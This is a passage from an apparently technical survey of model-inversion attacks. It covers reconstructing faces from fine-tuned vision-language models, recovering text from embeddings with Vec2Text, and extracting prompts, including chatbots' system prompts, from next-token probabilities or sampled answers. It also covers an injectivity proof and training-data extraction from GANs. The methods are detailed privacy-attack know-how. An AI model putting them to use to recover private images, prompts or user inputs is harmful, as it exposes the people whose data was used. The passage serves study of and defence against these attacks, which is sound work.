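5. The chosen token joins the end of the sequence, and the language model runs again to produce the next one.

LLaVA-v1.6, one of the models that Nguyen and colleagues attacked, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each time it generates a token, it is therefore a classifier with 32,000 classes, which is why much of the attack on classifiers still works.

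### The probability of an answer

Let x be the image, t the question and y₁, …, y_m the tokens of the target answer. The probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(y | t, x) = p(y₁ | t, x) · p(y₂ | t, x, y₁) ⋯ p(y_m | t, x, y₁, …, y_{m−1})

The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the attack loss is

attack loss(x) = −Σ_i log p(y_i | t, x, y₁, …, y_{i−1}) − log p(x)

Each term in the sum is the cross-entropy for one token, given the image, the question and the tokens before it. The attacker takes those earlier tokens from the target answer, even if the model would have generated different ones. This keeps the search smooth, because the probability of a fixed token changes gradually with the image and has a gradient, whereas the model's own choice of token changes abruptly.

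As a made-up example, take the name "Anna Kowalski", split into three tokens. For some candidate image, the model might give these probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Kow | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| alski | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The probability of the whole name is 0.0099, and the total loss is about 4.6. Most of the loss comes from "Anna", because the candidate face does not yet look like anyone of that name. The token "Kow" separates Anna Kowalski from any other Annas in the training data. But if only one surname in the data starts with "Kow", the model can predict "alski" from the text alone, and would give it a probability close to 0.99 for almost any face.

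Cross-entropy handles this fairly well, because its gradient for the logit of "alski" is only −0.01. The gradients of max-margin and logit maximisation don't shrink in this way, so the attack still puts as much weight on raising the logit of "alski" as on raising that of "Anna". Image changes that raise the logit of "alski" may have nothing to do with Anna Kowalski's face.

### Four ways to combine the tokens

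Nguyen and colleagues compared four strategies that give the search the same total number of updates but differ in how each update uses the tokens.

- **One update per token.** The attacker adjusts the image once to make "Anna" more probable, once for "Kow" and once for "alski", then starts again with "Anna".
- **Several updates per token.** The attacker spends the first third of the search on "Anna", the next third on "Kow" and the last third on "alski". The reasoning is that the model generates tokens in order, so the search should get the early ones right before it moves on.
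- **An average over the answer.** The attacker computes all three losses for the same image and makes one update from their average. With cross-entropy this is the misfit derived above, divided by the number of tokens.
- **A weighted average.** The attacker gives more weight to the tokens that depend more on the image.

The weights in the 2026 version come from the model's attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of the sequence when it computes the next token. If a_i measures how strongly the model attends to the image when it produces token i, the weight of that token is

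a_i / Σ_j a_j

If the three tokens have attention values of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The attacker recomputes the weights at every update because attention shifts as the image gets closer to the target. Nguyen and colleagues plotted these shifts for their four models and found that some tokens in an answer attended strongly to the image and others hardly at all.

The 2025 version instead averaged the loss over only the tokens that the model did not yet predict with high confidence, regardless of attention.

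### Results on fine-tuned models

The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and MiniGPT-v2, and later InternVL2.5, on questions and answers they made from three image collections. FaceScrub has 106,836 photographs of 530 celebrities. CelebA also contains celebrity photographs, and the researchers used the 1,000 people with the most pictures. Stanford Dogs covers 120 breeds. The question was "Who is the person in the image?", answered with a name, or "What breed is this dog?", answered with a breed.

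The attacker's prior was a generator trained on public portraits or, for the dogs, on public pictures of dogs. Nguyen and colleagues applied three losses to each token: cross-entropy, max-margin and logit maximisation. The table gives the attack accuracy on LLaVA and FaceScrub from the 2025 version, measured by a separate evaluation classifier. Random guessing would score about 0.2%.

| Strategy | Cross-entropy | Max-margin | Logit maximisation |
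|---|---|---|---|
| One update per token | 17.7% | 17.3% | 21.8% |
| Several updates per token | 6.4% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| Average over the answer | 18.3% | 32.8% | 33.5% |
| Average weighted by low confidence | 22.3% | 34.9% | 37.0% |

Averaging the loss over the answer, rather than updating one token at a time, raised accuracy from 17.3% to 32.8% with max-margin and from 21.8% to 33.5% with logit maximisation, but barely helped with cross-entropy. A plausible reason is that the logit losses produce full-strength updates even for tokens that are already right. When each token gets its own update, one token's update can undo another's progress, whereas averaging combines them into a single update that takes every token into account. Cross-entropy avoids some of this conflict, but its progress stalls as the probabilities rise, as it does on classifiers.

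Finishing the updates for each token before moving to the next was the worst strategy with every loss. Once the search moves past "Anna", the loss no longer keeps that token probable, and the last updates are for tokens that may depend very little on the face. The model's answers to the finished images confirm this, since fewer than 30% contained the target name, compared with 60% to 79% for one update per token and over 95% for the two averaging strategies.

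Those figures also show that a correct answer from the model is weak evidence that a reconstruction resembles the person. With averaging, LLaVA gave the right name for nearly every reconstruction, but the evaluation classifier recognised only about a third of them. The other images are in the level set of the name but are not good likenesses of the person, even though the generator ensured they were faces.

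The strategies ranked in the same order on the other two collections. With logit maximisation, the weighted average reached 40.8% on CelebA and 58.3% on dog breeds, while the plain average reached 38.3% and 53.7%. The attack was much weaker on other models. On FaceScrub, it reached 15.3% against MiniGPT-v2 and 14.9% against Qwen2.5-VL.

The CelebA results are the best evidence that the attack recovers something from the fine-tuning data. FaceScrub labels actors' faces with their real names, so a model might connect some of those names with faces before fine-tuning. CelebA comes without names, so the researchers made up 1,000 at random. The model could learn to match these names to faces only from the fine-tuning data, and the attack did at least as well on CelebA as on FaceScrub.

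### Whether attention is the right weight

Nguyen and colleagues ran the plain average and the attention-weighted average three times each on LLaVA and FaceScrub, using logit maximisation. Attention weighting raised mean accuracy from 33.5% to 37.8%, a much larger difference than the variation between runs. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each reconstruction showed the right person, the mean rose from 57.8% to 59.5%, but the standard deviations were about one point, so that gain is less certain.

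The older rule, which used confidence instead of attention, reached 37.0% in the same setting. The two rules perform almost equally well, although they can weight tokens quite differently. The older rule ignores a token only when its probability is almost 1 and weights all the others equally. In the example, it would give all three tokens the same weight, whereas the attention rule gives "Anna" 0.6. The experiments therefore support giving some tokens less weight, but they are weak evidence that attention is the best way to choose them. A more direct measure would be how much a token's probability changes when the attacker swaps in a different image.

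The wording of the question made little difference to accuracy. Three versions, including "What is the person's name in the image?", gave accuracies between 37.1% and 37.8%, though all three asked for the same thing.

### What the human judges saw

*Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* reports attack accuracies of 53.42% to 61.21% in human evaluation, across different models and image collections. Each judge saw a reconstruction next to four real photographs of the target and had up to a minute to say whether they showed the same person.

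The human judges' test is easier to pass than the evaluation classifier's, which requires picking one person out of 530. In the 2025 version, judges accepted 57.74% of the reconstructions from Qwen2.5-VL, while the classifier recognised only 14.9%. The human score would be easier to interpret if we knew how often judges also accept a stranger of the same age, sex and hair colour.

The score also changed a good deal between versions. For LLaVA on FaceScrub, judges accepted 75.31% of the reconstructions in 2025. The 2026 figure is at most 61.21%, even though the classifier's accuracy rose slightly. Differences between the judges, or in how they understood the question, may matter as much as differences between attacks.

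Nguyen and colleagues report 4,240 participants for FaceScrub, 8,000 for CelebA and 960 for the dogs. These figures probably count images, with one judgement per image, because each is exactly eight times the number of people or breeds, and the attack keeps eight images per person or breed.

Even at 61%, the attack would be a serious privacy risk for anyone whose face is not public, but attacks on ordinary face recognisers do much better. The Plug & Play attack reached about 94% on a classifier for the same 530 people. It used the same kind of generator, and Nguyen and colleagues used the same evaluation network. The attacks differ in other ways, so the gap does not prove that vision-language models are safer.

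The vision encoder may limit how well an attacker can reconstruct a face. When an ordinary face recogniser trains on private photographs, all its layers can adapt to those faces. Many developers of vision-language models instead freeze the encoder and train mainly the language model, sometimes with the projector. Whatever such a model learns about a person in the photographs is then stored in the parts that connect the encoder's vectors to that person's name. The attacker can still compute gradients through the frozen encoder, but if two faces produce the same vectors, the model's answers can't distinguish them, and the generator has to fill in the details that the encoder discards.

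### Publicly released models

Nguyen and colleagues also attacked the released versions of LLaVA-v1.6 and MiniGPT-v2, without training them further. The target outputs were celebrities' names, such as Beyoncé, George Clooney and Barack Obama. They show the reconstructions beside photographs of the same people from the models' training data, and many readers would probably see a resemblance.

These are selected examples, reported without a success rate. They are also weak evidence about leaks of private data, since thousands of photographs of each celebrity are public. Each likeness is only a representative reconstruction. If the encoder was frozen, the model's developer may not be the source of the leak, because the encoder's ability to tell these faces apart came from its earlier training.

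A more informative test would use people who appear in only a few training images and are unknown to the public. It is unclear whether a released model can name such people. If it can't, this attack has no target output.

### A class label spelled out in tokens

The attack is similar to one on a classifier. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers "Who is the person in the image?" only with one of the 530 names. The probabilities of the full names then add up to 1, like class probabilities, and the misfit −log p(y | t, x) is exactly the classifier's cross-entropy, −log p_c. Splitting the name into tokens doesn't change this loss, and matters only when the attacker uses a logit loss, weights the tokens differently or makes a separate update for each token.

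The task also has the conditions that make face recognisers easy to attack, such as a finite list of targets and a good prior. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack remains untested on natural scenes and medical images.

A free-form answer would change several of these conditions. For example, an attacker trying to reconstruct a patient's scan from a model trained on medical scans and doctors' reports would need the text of that patient's report, which is usually as private as the scan. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the question and the correct answer, which is much less realistic when the answer is a medical report than when it is a name.

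Free-form answers can also express the same content in many ways. Because p(y | t, x) is the probability of one exact wording, captions such as "a brown dog on a beach" and "a dog standing on the sand" split the probability between them. If a photograph has 20 equally good captions, the model might give each a probability of 5%, so the true photograph has a loss of 3.0. An unnatural image that makes the model produce one of those captions half the time has a loss of only 0.69 for that caption. The search would select this image over the photograph, even with a perfect model and the correct caption. This does not happen in regression with an exact output, where the true input always has zero misfit.

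In principle, the attacker could add up the probabilities of all acceptable answers before taking the logarithm:

misfit(x) = −log Σ_{y′ ∈ S} p(y′ | t, x)

Here S is the set of answers with the same meaning. For a long answer, S is too large to list, so an attacker would have to sample from it or compare meanings in some other way.

A longer answer could also help the attacker. A caption such as "a man at a bus stop" fits many photographs, but each extra detail about his coat, the weather or the street narrows the level set, much as a second output does in regression. Words such as "the" and "on" add little because they are often predictable from the text, so attention weighting might matter more for a paragraph than for a name of three or four tokens.

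Jain and Stergiou (2025), in *MIMIC*, come closest to testing longer answers. They wanted to see what vision-language models associate with a word, not to recover private data. Their method searches over pixels for an image that raises the probability of the target tokens. The targets ranged from two tokens or fewer to seven or more, and the models' answers to the finished images matched the targets about equally well at every length.

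Reconstructing realistic images required a strong prior. Jain and Stergiou measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for more realistic sets. With the token loss alone, one model's images scored 422. Adding a penalty on unusual activations in the vision encoder, similar to the one in DeepInversion, reduced this to 317, and further penalties on noise and abrupt changes reduced it to 178. The activation penalty used typical activations from real images of the target object, which an attacker who wants a private photograph would not have.

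Even the longer targets in *MIMIC* were mostly names of things, such as "magnetic compass", and the standard question gave the model a choice between the target and one alternative. The experiments show that the loss can steer a model towards several tokens in a row, but not that an attacker can reconstruct a photograph from its description.

### What later work attacks instead

These attacks need white-box access, and the best version also uses the model's attention values. An attacker would have both if a company released the weights of a model it had fine-tuned on private photographs. If the company offered the model only through a website, the attacker would need a black-box search, which Nguyen and colleagues did not attempt.

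In their survey, Zhou and colleagues list no other attack that reconstructs training images from a vision-language model's generated answers. The most similar attacks target CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors and places matching pairs close together. DDMI and LeakyCLIP both use diffusion-based image generators to recover training images from these vectors. Both attacks also need white-box access, but their target is a whole vector, which can contain much more information about an image than a person's name does.

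Most of the newer work tries to recover what a user has just sent to a model instead of the model's training data. Jin and colleagues study models that run partly on the user's device and partly on a cloud server. The device processes the image and the question through the first layers and sends the server the hidden states, the language model's internal vectors. To recover the image and text, the server first estimates them with trained networks. It then adjusts the estimated image so that the hidden states this image would produce are closer to the ones the device sent.

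This attack recovered up to 99% of the text tokens, and its mean squared error on images was about half that of the strongest earlier methods. The attacker has a vector for every visual token, so the task is much less ambiguous than reconstructing a face from a name. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026) targets users' images in a similar setting with only black-box access.

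*The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) compares models that have a separate vision encoder with models that pass image patches to the language model more directly, and so have no frozen encoder to discard private details. The tests include reading five-character access codes from the visual tokens of synthetic document pages.

Gradient inversion has also been tried on these models, but only to a limited extent. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) mainly attacks vision transformers in federated learning, but includes one test on SigLIP, which matches images with captions as CLIP does. The server knows the captions and only has to recover the images, in batches of four. On CIFAR-10, the attack clearly beat an earlier method. Every caption was "This is an image of" followed by the class name, so here too the text was little more than a label.

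## Recovering text inputs from language-model outputs and embeddings

The attacker has either a language model's output or an embedding, which is a vector that represents a text, and tries to recover the secret input text. This search is much harder than the search for an image, because an attacker can reduce the attack loss by changing a candidate image a little at a time, and text does not allow such small changes.

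The secret here is usually something a person or company gave to an already trained model, rather than training data. It might be a medical note in a searchable archive, a question a user typed, or a system prompt, the hidden instructions a company places before each user's message. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) treats prompt recovery as a form of model inversion that targets a specific prompt and tries to filter out information about the training data. The attacker doesn't have to guess a target output, because the model has already produced one from the secret.

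*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproducibility study, defines inversion as finding a text approximately equal to the original. Most experiments also report the share of texts recovered exactly. This stricter measure matters for text because a phone number with one wrong digit is useless, whereas a rough likeness of a face can still identify someone.

### Why a new loss is not enough

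The attack loss for an embedding is easy to write. If φ is the embedding model and e is the embedding the attacker holds, it is

attack loss(x) = 1 − cos(φ(x), e)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The original text has a loss of zero, and other texts rarely do.

That text is hard to find. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens. Gradients help less than they do with images. A language model turns each token into a vector, and the gradient shows how to move that vector, but a small step from the vector for "asthma" reaches a point that matches no token. Rounding to the nearest token usually gives "asthma" again.

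*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes an attack on GPT-2 that uses the model's weights and its hidden states at every position in a text. The attack adjusts a free vector until it reproduces the hidden state at one position, then tests the real tokens nearest to that vector. Testing up to 2,000 tokens per position, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts exactly. With up to 10,000 tokens and twice as many gradient steps, it recovered 97.5%. In some of the failures, the free vector matched the hidden state well but the nearest tokens were wrong. Most of these errors involved common function words, whose vectors lie close together.

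Many attackers have no gradients at all, because companies offer their models only through queries. The usual solution is to train a second model, called an inverter, to predict the input from the output. The attacker runs the target model on many texts, keeps each text x with its output e, and trains the inverter's weights ψ to minimise

training loss(ψ) = −Σ_i log q_ψ(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, e)

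This loss has the same form as the token-sequence attack loss for vision-language models, but the tokens come from the input instead of the answer. The attacker also adjusts the weights of an inverter model instead of a candidate input. Most of the computation happens once, during training, and the inverter can then guess the text behind any new output.

The inverter also learns the prior, or which texts are likely, from its training examples. It assigns a separate probability to each possible text, so it doesn't average valid answers together, a problem Ren and colleagues warned about.

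### Inverting embeddings by repeated correction

Search systems store documents as embeddings to find texts with similar meanings. Some companies keep their documents and send only the embeddings to an outside database service. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such a service could reconstruct the documents. Its method, Vec2Text, needs the embedding and query access to the embedding model, but not the model's weights.

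Vec2Text starts with an inverter's guess at the text. The attacker embeds the guess, then gives a second trained model, the corrector, the guess, its embedding, the target embedding, and the difference between the two embeddings. The corrector's output becomes the next guess, and the process repeats. An optional beam search keeps several candidates in each round, chosen because their embeddings are closest to the target.

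In one example, the first guess got a German artist's name right but the birthplace and date of birth wrong. The third guess was missing only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly. GTR-base is an open embedding model, and ada-002 is a commercial one from OpenAI.

| Embedding model and text length | 1 correction | 50 corrections | 50 corrections with beam search |
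|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 0.0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| ada-002, about 32 tokens | 5.2% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| ada-002, about 81 tokens | 1.4% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

Most of the success comes from comparing embeddings. In a separate test, a corrector given the embedding of each guess recovered 52.0% of texts after 50 rounds, while one without this feedback recovered 4.2%. The inverter and corrector propose whole sentences, but the attack loss still measures how close each one's embedding is to the target's.

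Exact recovery falls sharply as texts get longer, but an inexact reconstruction can still reveal a lot. Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on GTR-base embeddings of hospital notes cut to 32 tokens. Other researchers had already replaced the patients' names in these notes with fake ones. Vec2Text recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, retrained Vec2Text for newer commercial models. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, training took about 61 hours on five GPUs. The attack recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The health-related texts were questions and requests containing words such as "symptom", not medical records, and their repetitive phrasing may have made them easier to recover.

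In the same tests, recovery of general instructions from GTR-base was only 11.1%, compared with 92% in the original paper. Elaasar and Lopes used at most five corrections and no beam search, and their test texts came from different sources than the training texts. Their figures are therefore better read as the result of a low-compute attack than as a limit on what can be recovered from these embeddings.

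*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two newer attacks that need less preparation. ALGEN trains a text generator for the attacker's own embedding model, then learns a linear map from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's. Zero2Text needs no leaked examples or advance training. An ordinary language model proposes sentences, and the attacker queries the victim's embedding model to learn how to score them. All the attacks the paper compares still require either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026), the attacker sees only embeddings with added noise and trains another network to remove the noise before inversion.

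### Recovering prompts from next-token probabilities

Most of a language model's next-token probabilities are tiny and have almost no effect on the answer, but they still depend on the prompt. Morris, Zhao and colleagues replaced one word near the start of Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared the probabilities at later positions. The likely next tokens soon had almost the same probabilities as before, but the probabilities of unlikely tokens still differed slightly.

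The researchers' inverter uses the full probability vector for a single next token. Llama 2, the target model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so they cut the vector of log-probabilities into 42 pieces and fed each piece to the inverter as if it were a word. They trained the inverter on about 2.3 million prompts. It recovered 26.6% of new prompts exactly from the base model and 23.4% from the chat version. An inverter trained on the chat model's sampled text, without probabilities, recovered none exactly.

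The inverter did worse on different kinds of prompts, recovering 8.2% of a set of coding requests from the chat model. It also tended to get names wrong. For example, it reconstructed a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as a similar question about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

Companies rarely return all of a model's next-token probabilities, but some let users raise the logit of a chosen token. Morris and colleagues show that an attacker can calculate a token's probability from how much its logit has to rise before the model picks it. Doing this for the whole vocabulary takes very many queries.

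Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, reduced this cost. A language model computes its logits by multiplying its last hidden state h by a fixed matrix, so the logit of token i is w_i·h, where w_i is one row of the matrix. Taking the ratio of two probabilities cancels the softmax denominator:

log(p_i / p_r) = (w_i − w_r)·h

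Here r is any reference token. This is the same kind of linear equation that let the bank recover a customer's features from class scores. If h has D entries, D independent equations contain all the information about h that is in the full probability vector. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacker therefore needs about 4,600 probabilities instead of 100,277. The attacker doesn't need to know the matrix, because the inverter can learn to work with a linearly transformed version of h.

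The saving makes it practical to use the probabilities from many steps of the answer. This helps because the answer often returns to parts of the prompt in later steps. In one example, the inverter could identify the word "afraid" in the prompt only after the model generated "fear".

With one step, Nazir and colleagues recovered 24.3% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat, about the same as the earlier inverter. With 64 steps, they recovered 51.1%. They recovered 60.5% of coding requests, compared with 16.9% for the best earlier method. On a newer model, Llama 3 Instruct, the attack recovered 32.6% of prompts with 32 steps.

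System prompts were much harder to recover than ordinary prompts. After extra training on 50 examples, the inverter's token overlap with the true system prompts was 51 out of 100 on one collection and 44 on another, compared with 89 for ordinary prompts. Nazir and colleagues suggest that developers' training discourages chat models from revealing system prompts. The inverter also transferred poorly to other models. On Mistral 7B, its token overlap was 38, while an inverter that used only text scored 61.

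### Recovering prompts from text alone

That text-only inverter, output-to-prompt (2024), combines about 64 answers to the same hidden prompt. In Nazir and colleagues' tests, it recovered 21.1% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat, nearly as many as the 2023 inverter recovered from one full probability vector.

An attacker can collect 64 answers if the secret is a chatbot's system prompt, because anyone who can use the chatbot can get many answers that depend on it. If the secret is another user's question, an attacker who intercepts the reply normally has just one answer. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes between these two cases, and its method also requires access to the model's weights.

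Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, try to recover a prompt from one answer without using the target model's weights or probabilities. They use the target model to write a continuation from every token in its vocabulary. They then reverse the order of the tokens and train a new model on the reversed sequences. Predicting the next token in a reversed text means predicting the previous token in the original, so the new model can work backwards from an answer to a prompt. They then train it further on 400 real prompts and their answers.

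The paper reports an exact-match score of 65% on 100 test prompts for a small chat model, Qwen3-0.6B, and 17% for Llama 2 Chat. The 65% probably isn't the share of whole prompts recovered, because 65 exact recoveries would put the average token overlap at 65% or higher, and the paper reports 63.6%. The score may instead count individual tokens in the right position. The method scored well above output-to-prompt on this measure but did worse on most measures of similarity in meaning.

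### Direct search on short inputs

*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) searches for the input directly instead of training an inverter. Its method, SODA, needs the target model's weights. SODA starts with a blend of every token in the vocabulary at each position and uses gradients to adjust the proportions. It regularly checks the text formed by the highest-weighted token at each position, and restarts from random proportions if the search gets stuck.

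The researchers tested SODA on random sequences of one to ten tokens, using a 33-million-parameter model and the full probabilities for one next token. SODA recovered 79.5% of the sequences exactly, while a trained inverter recovered 3.9%. Random sequences are hard for an inverter because a prior learned from ordinary language doesn't help. On children's stories like those in the model's training data, SODA recovered 95.7%.

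Input length is the main limit on recovery. On Qwen-2.5-3B, SODA recovered every one-token input, 42.4% of five-token inputs and none of the ten-token ones. On the 33-million-parameter model, it recovered no complete texts of 15 to 24 tokens, although it found 139 tokens of made-up personal information in them, less than 1% of the total.

### The injectivity result

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability 1, no two prompts give a language model the same hidden state at the last position. The function from prompts to these hidden states is then called injective. The proof applies to decoder-only transformers, the standard type of language model, with smooth components and a limited prompt length. It also assumes that the weights start at random values and that training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent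 steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

This can hold even though parts of a transformer discard information, because prompts are sequences of tokens, and there are only finitely many up to a given length. For example, in the regression model 2x₁ + x₂ with whole-number features, the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 3) both give 5. If the first coefficient is 2.0137 instead, they give 5.0274 and 5.0137. Two different whole-number inputs can have the same output only if the first coefficient is a ratio of whole numbers, and a coefficient drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being such a ratio.

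The proof for transformers follows similar reasoning. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights have probability zero of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different hidden states. They then show that gradient descent also has probability zero of moving the weights into that set.

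In trained models, no two of 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs) had the same last hidden state in any of the models or layers tested.

The paper's recovery algorithm, SIPIT, uses the hidden states at every position. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the attacker tries tokens until one reproduces it. The attacker then uses the first token and the second state to find the second token in the same way, and so on. For a 20-token prompt to GPT-2, this takes at most about a million trials, whereas there are about 10^94 possible prompts. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each.

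The main methods differ in what the attacker has to observe:

| Method | What the attacker observes | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues | Hidden states at every position | The model's weights |
| Free-vector search, Słowikowski and Majewski | Hidden states at every position | The model's weights |
| Vec2Text, Morris and colleagues | One embedding of the whole text | Queries to the embedding model |
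| Probability inverter, Morris and colleagues | All probabilities for one next token | Examples for training |
| Compact inverter, Nazir and colleagues | Some of the probabilities at each of many steps | Examples for training |
| SODA, Skapars and colleagues | Probabilities, or text with much less success | The model's weights |
| Reversed model, Suhail and colleagues | One text answer | Queries to a model and some example prompts |

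### Does injectivity mean that answers reveal prompts?

Nikolaou and colleagues do not claim that a language model's answer is enough to recover its prompt, although the phrase "hence invertible" could suggest it. The argument for that claim would need several further steps, the last of which fails.

The premise that different prompts have different hidden states is well supported. The theorem covers gradient descent, including training on small batches, but not Adam, a more complicated method that many developers use. The collision tests suggest that this gap doesn't matter much in practice.

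The hidden states also have to be far enough apart to stay distinct after rounding and noise, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum distance. In the regression example, rounding to one decimal place would make both outputs 5.0. The distances in real models look adequate, since the closest pair of last hidden states in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, and SIPIT still worked on models whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits.

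A text input can be impossible to find even when it is the only one that fits. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes models that are invertible on text inputs in principle from models for which someone can find a working inverse. SIPIT is fast because it can solve for one token at a time. The last hidden state alone also identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state to future work.

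The next-token probabilities usually preserve the information in the last hidden state, h. Under the equation that Nazir and colleagues use, exact probabilities determine h as long as the matrix supplies D independent equations, where D is the dimension of h. This explains how SODA can recover short inputs from probabilities alone.

Sampled text reveals less about a prompt than the model's output probabilities do. Suppose "What is the capital of France?" gives the answer "Paris" with probability 0.97, and "Name France's capital" gives it with probability 0.95. An attacker can tell the prompts apart by their probability vectors, but has almost no evidence either way after seeing only "Paris". Removing the randomness doesn't solve the problem, because a one-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,257 can't distinguish between 10^47 ten-token prompts.

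Skapars and colleagues measured how much this matters. They used SODA on random inputs of one to three tokens and varied how much of the output the attacker could see. The figures are the shares of inputs recovered exactly:

| What the attacker sees at each step | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen token only | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| The top logit | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
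| The top 10 logits | 34.7% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| All 50,257 logits | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

The figures in the first row are low because the text-only attack loss is zero for every input that would make the model choose the same tokens, and many inputs can do that. They are not due to a lack of injectivity, since the model and search method were the same throughout.

Repeated sampling restores some of the lost information. With about 400 answers to the same hidden prompt, an attacker could begin to tell a 97% chance of "Paris" from a 95% chance. Very unlikely tokens, which contain much of the information about the prompt, would still almost never appear. Collecting that many answers is feasible for a chatbot's system prompt, but not for a question that another user asked once.

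## Recovering training data from generative models

A generative model's private records are examples of what the developer trained it to output, so an attacker may obtain one just by running the model. Researchers call this training data extraction. With a classifier or regression model, the attacker has to work backwards from an output because the private records are inputs. Training data extraction also differs from prompt recovery, which looks for text that a user typed into the model.

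The reversal removes half of the attack loss, −log p(y | x) − log p(x). If a model generates images without a label or caption, there is no target output y to match, and the misfit term disappears. What remains is

attack loss(x) = −log p_θ(x)

where p_θ(x) is the probability that the target model outputs x. In attacks on face recognisers, the prior is a separate generator trained on public photographs. Here the target model is itself the prior, and its developer fitted it to the private data.

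### Why a probable output need not be a training example

Minimising this loss finds the model's most probable output, which may not be a record in the training data. Suppose a developer fits a normal distribution to the heights of two people, 160 cm and 180 cm. The distribution has a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. Its most probable output is 170 cm, which is neither person's height but is about 1.65 times as probable as either.

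A memorised record can also be much less probable than an ordinary output. Suppose a company trains a text model on its staff's messages, which include "My locker code is 739204" but not "Thank you for your message". The table gives made-up probabilities for both sentences under the target model and under a reference model trained on similar messages from elsewhere.

| Sentence | In the training data | Target model | Reference model | Reduction in −log p |
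|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank you for your message | No | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| My locker code is 739204 | Yes | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 billion | 11.5 |

Both models give the words "My locker code is" a probability of 1 in 100,000. The reference model then gives the correct six digits a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, no better than a random guess, while the target model gives them a probability of 1 in 10. Ranking the sentences by probability puts the wrong one first, with 1,000 times the probability of the training record. Comparing the two models identifies the training record, which is 100,000 times as probable under the target model as under the reference model.

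An attacker without a reference model needs another sign of memorisation, such as repeated output. In this example, a model that had memorised the six digits would keep completing the sentence with them, whereas guessed digits would vary.

### Reconstruction error for GANs

A GAN turns a random vector z into an image but does not give the image's probability. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Leaks*, estimate it from how closely the generator G can reproduce an image x:

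p(x) ≈ (1/k) Σ_i exp(−L(x, G(z_i)))

Here L is a distance between images and z_1, …, z_k are random vectors. The exponential shrinks so quickly with distance that the generated image closest to x accounts for most of the sum. Up to a constant, −log p(x) is therefore about equal to the smallest L(x, G(z)) that the attacker can find. The attacker searches over z much as in attacks on face recognisers, but tries to match a given image instead of reaching a high class score.

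The distance combines squared pixel differences, differences between features that a neural network computes from the two images, and the penalty (‖z‖² − d)², where d is the number of entries in the generator's input vector z. The penalty keeps the length of z close to that of a typical random input, so the search avoids vectors that the generator would almost never receive.

This attack is a form of membership inference and can't reveal an unknown image, because the attacker needs x to compute the loss.

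Reconstruction error has the same flaw as raw probability, since any generator can reproduce a plain image well. Chen, Yu and colleagues therefore train a reference GAN on related images that don't overlap with the target's training data, and subtract its reconstruction error from the target model's. They measure success by the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing would score 0.5. Subtracting the reference error improved the score for every model and type of access they tested, including a gain of 0.2 for one model.

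The attack became much weaker as the training set grew. For two GANs trained on up to 512 face photographs, the score was above 0.95, even when the attacker could only collect generated images and pick the one nearest to x. When the attacker had access to the generator's weights, the attack remained effective for training sets of up to 20,000 face photographs, 8,192 medical records or 2,048 location histories. *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023) gives a less favourable assessment, crediting *GAN-Leaks* with good accuracy on datasets of fewer than 1,000 images.

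### The denoising loss

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for generating images. During training, the developer adds random noise ε to an image x, and a network f learns to predict the noise. The training loss for one image is

‖ε − f(√a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε, t)‖²

The time step t sets the amount of noise. The image is clean at t = 0, where a_t is 1, and pure noise at the last step, where a_t is 0. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps.

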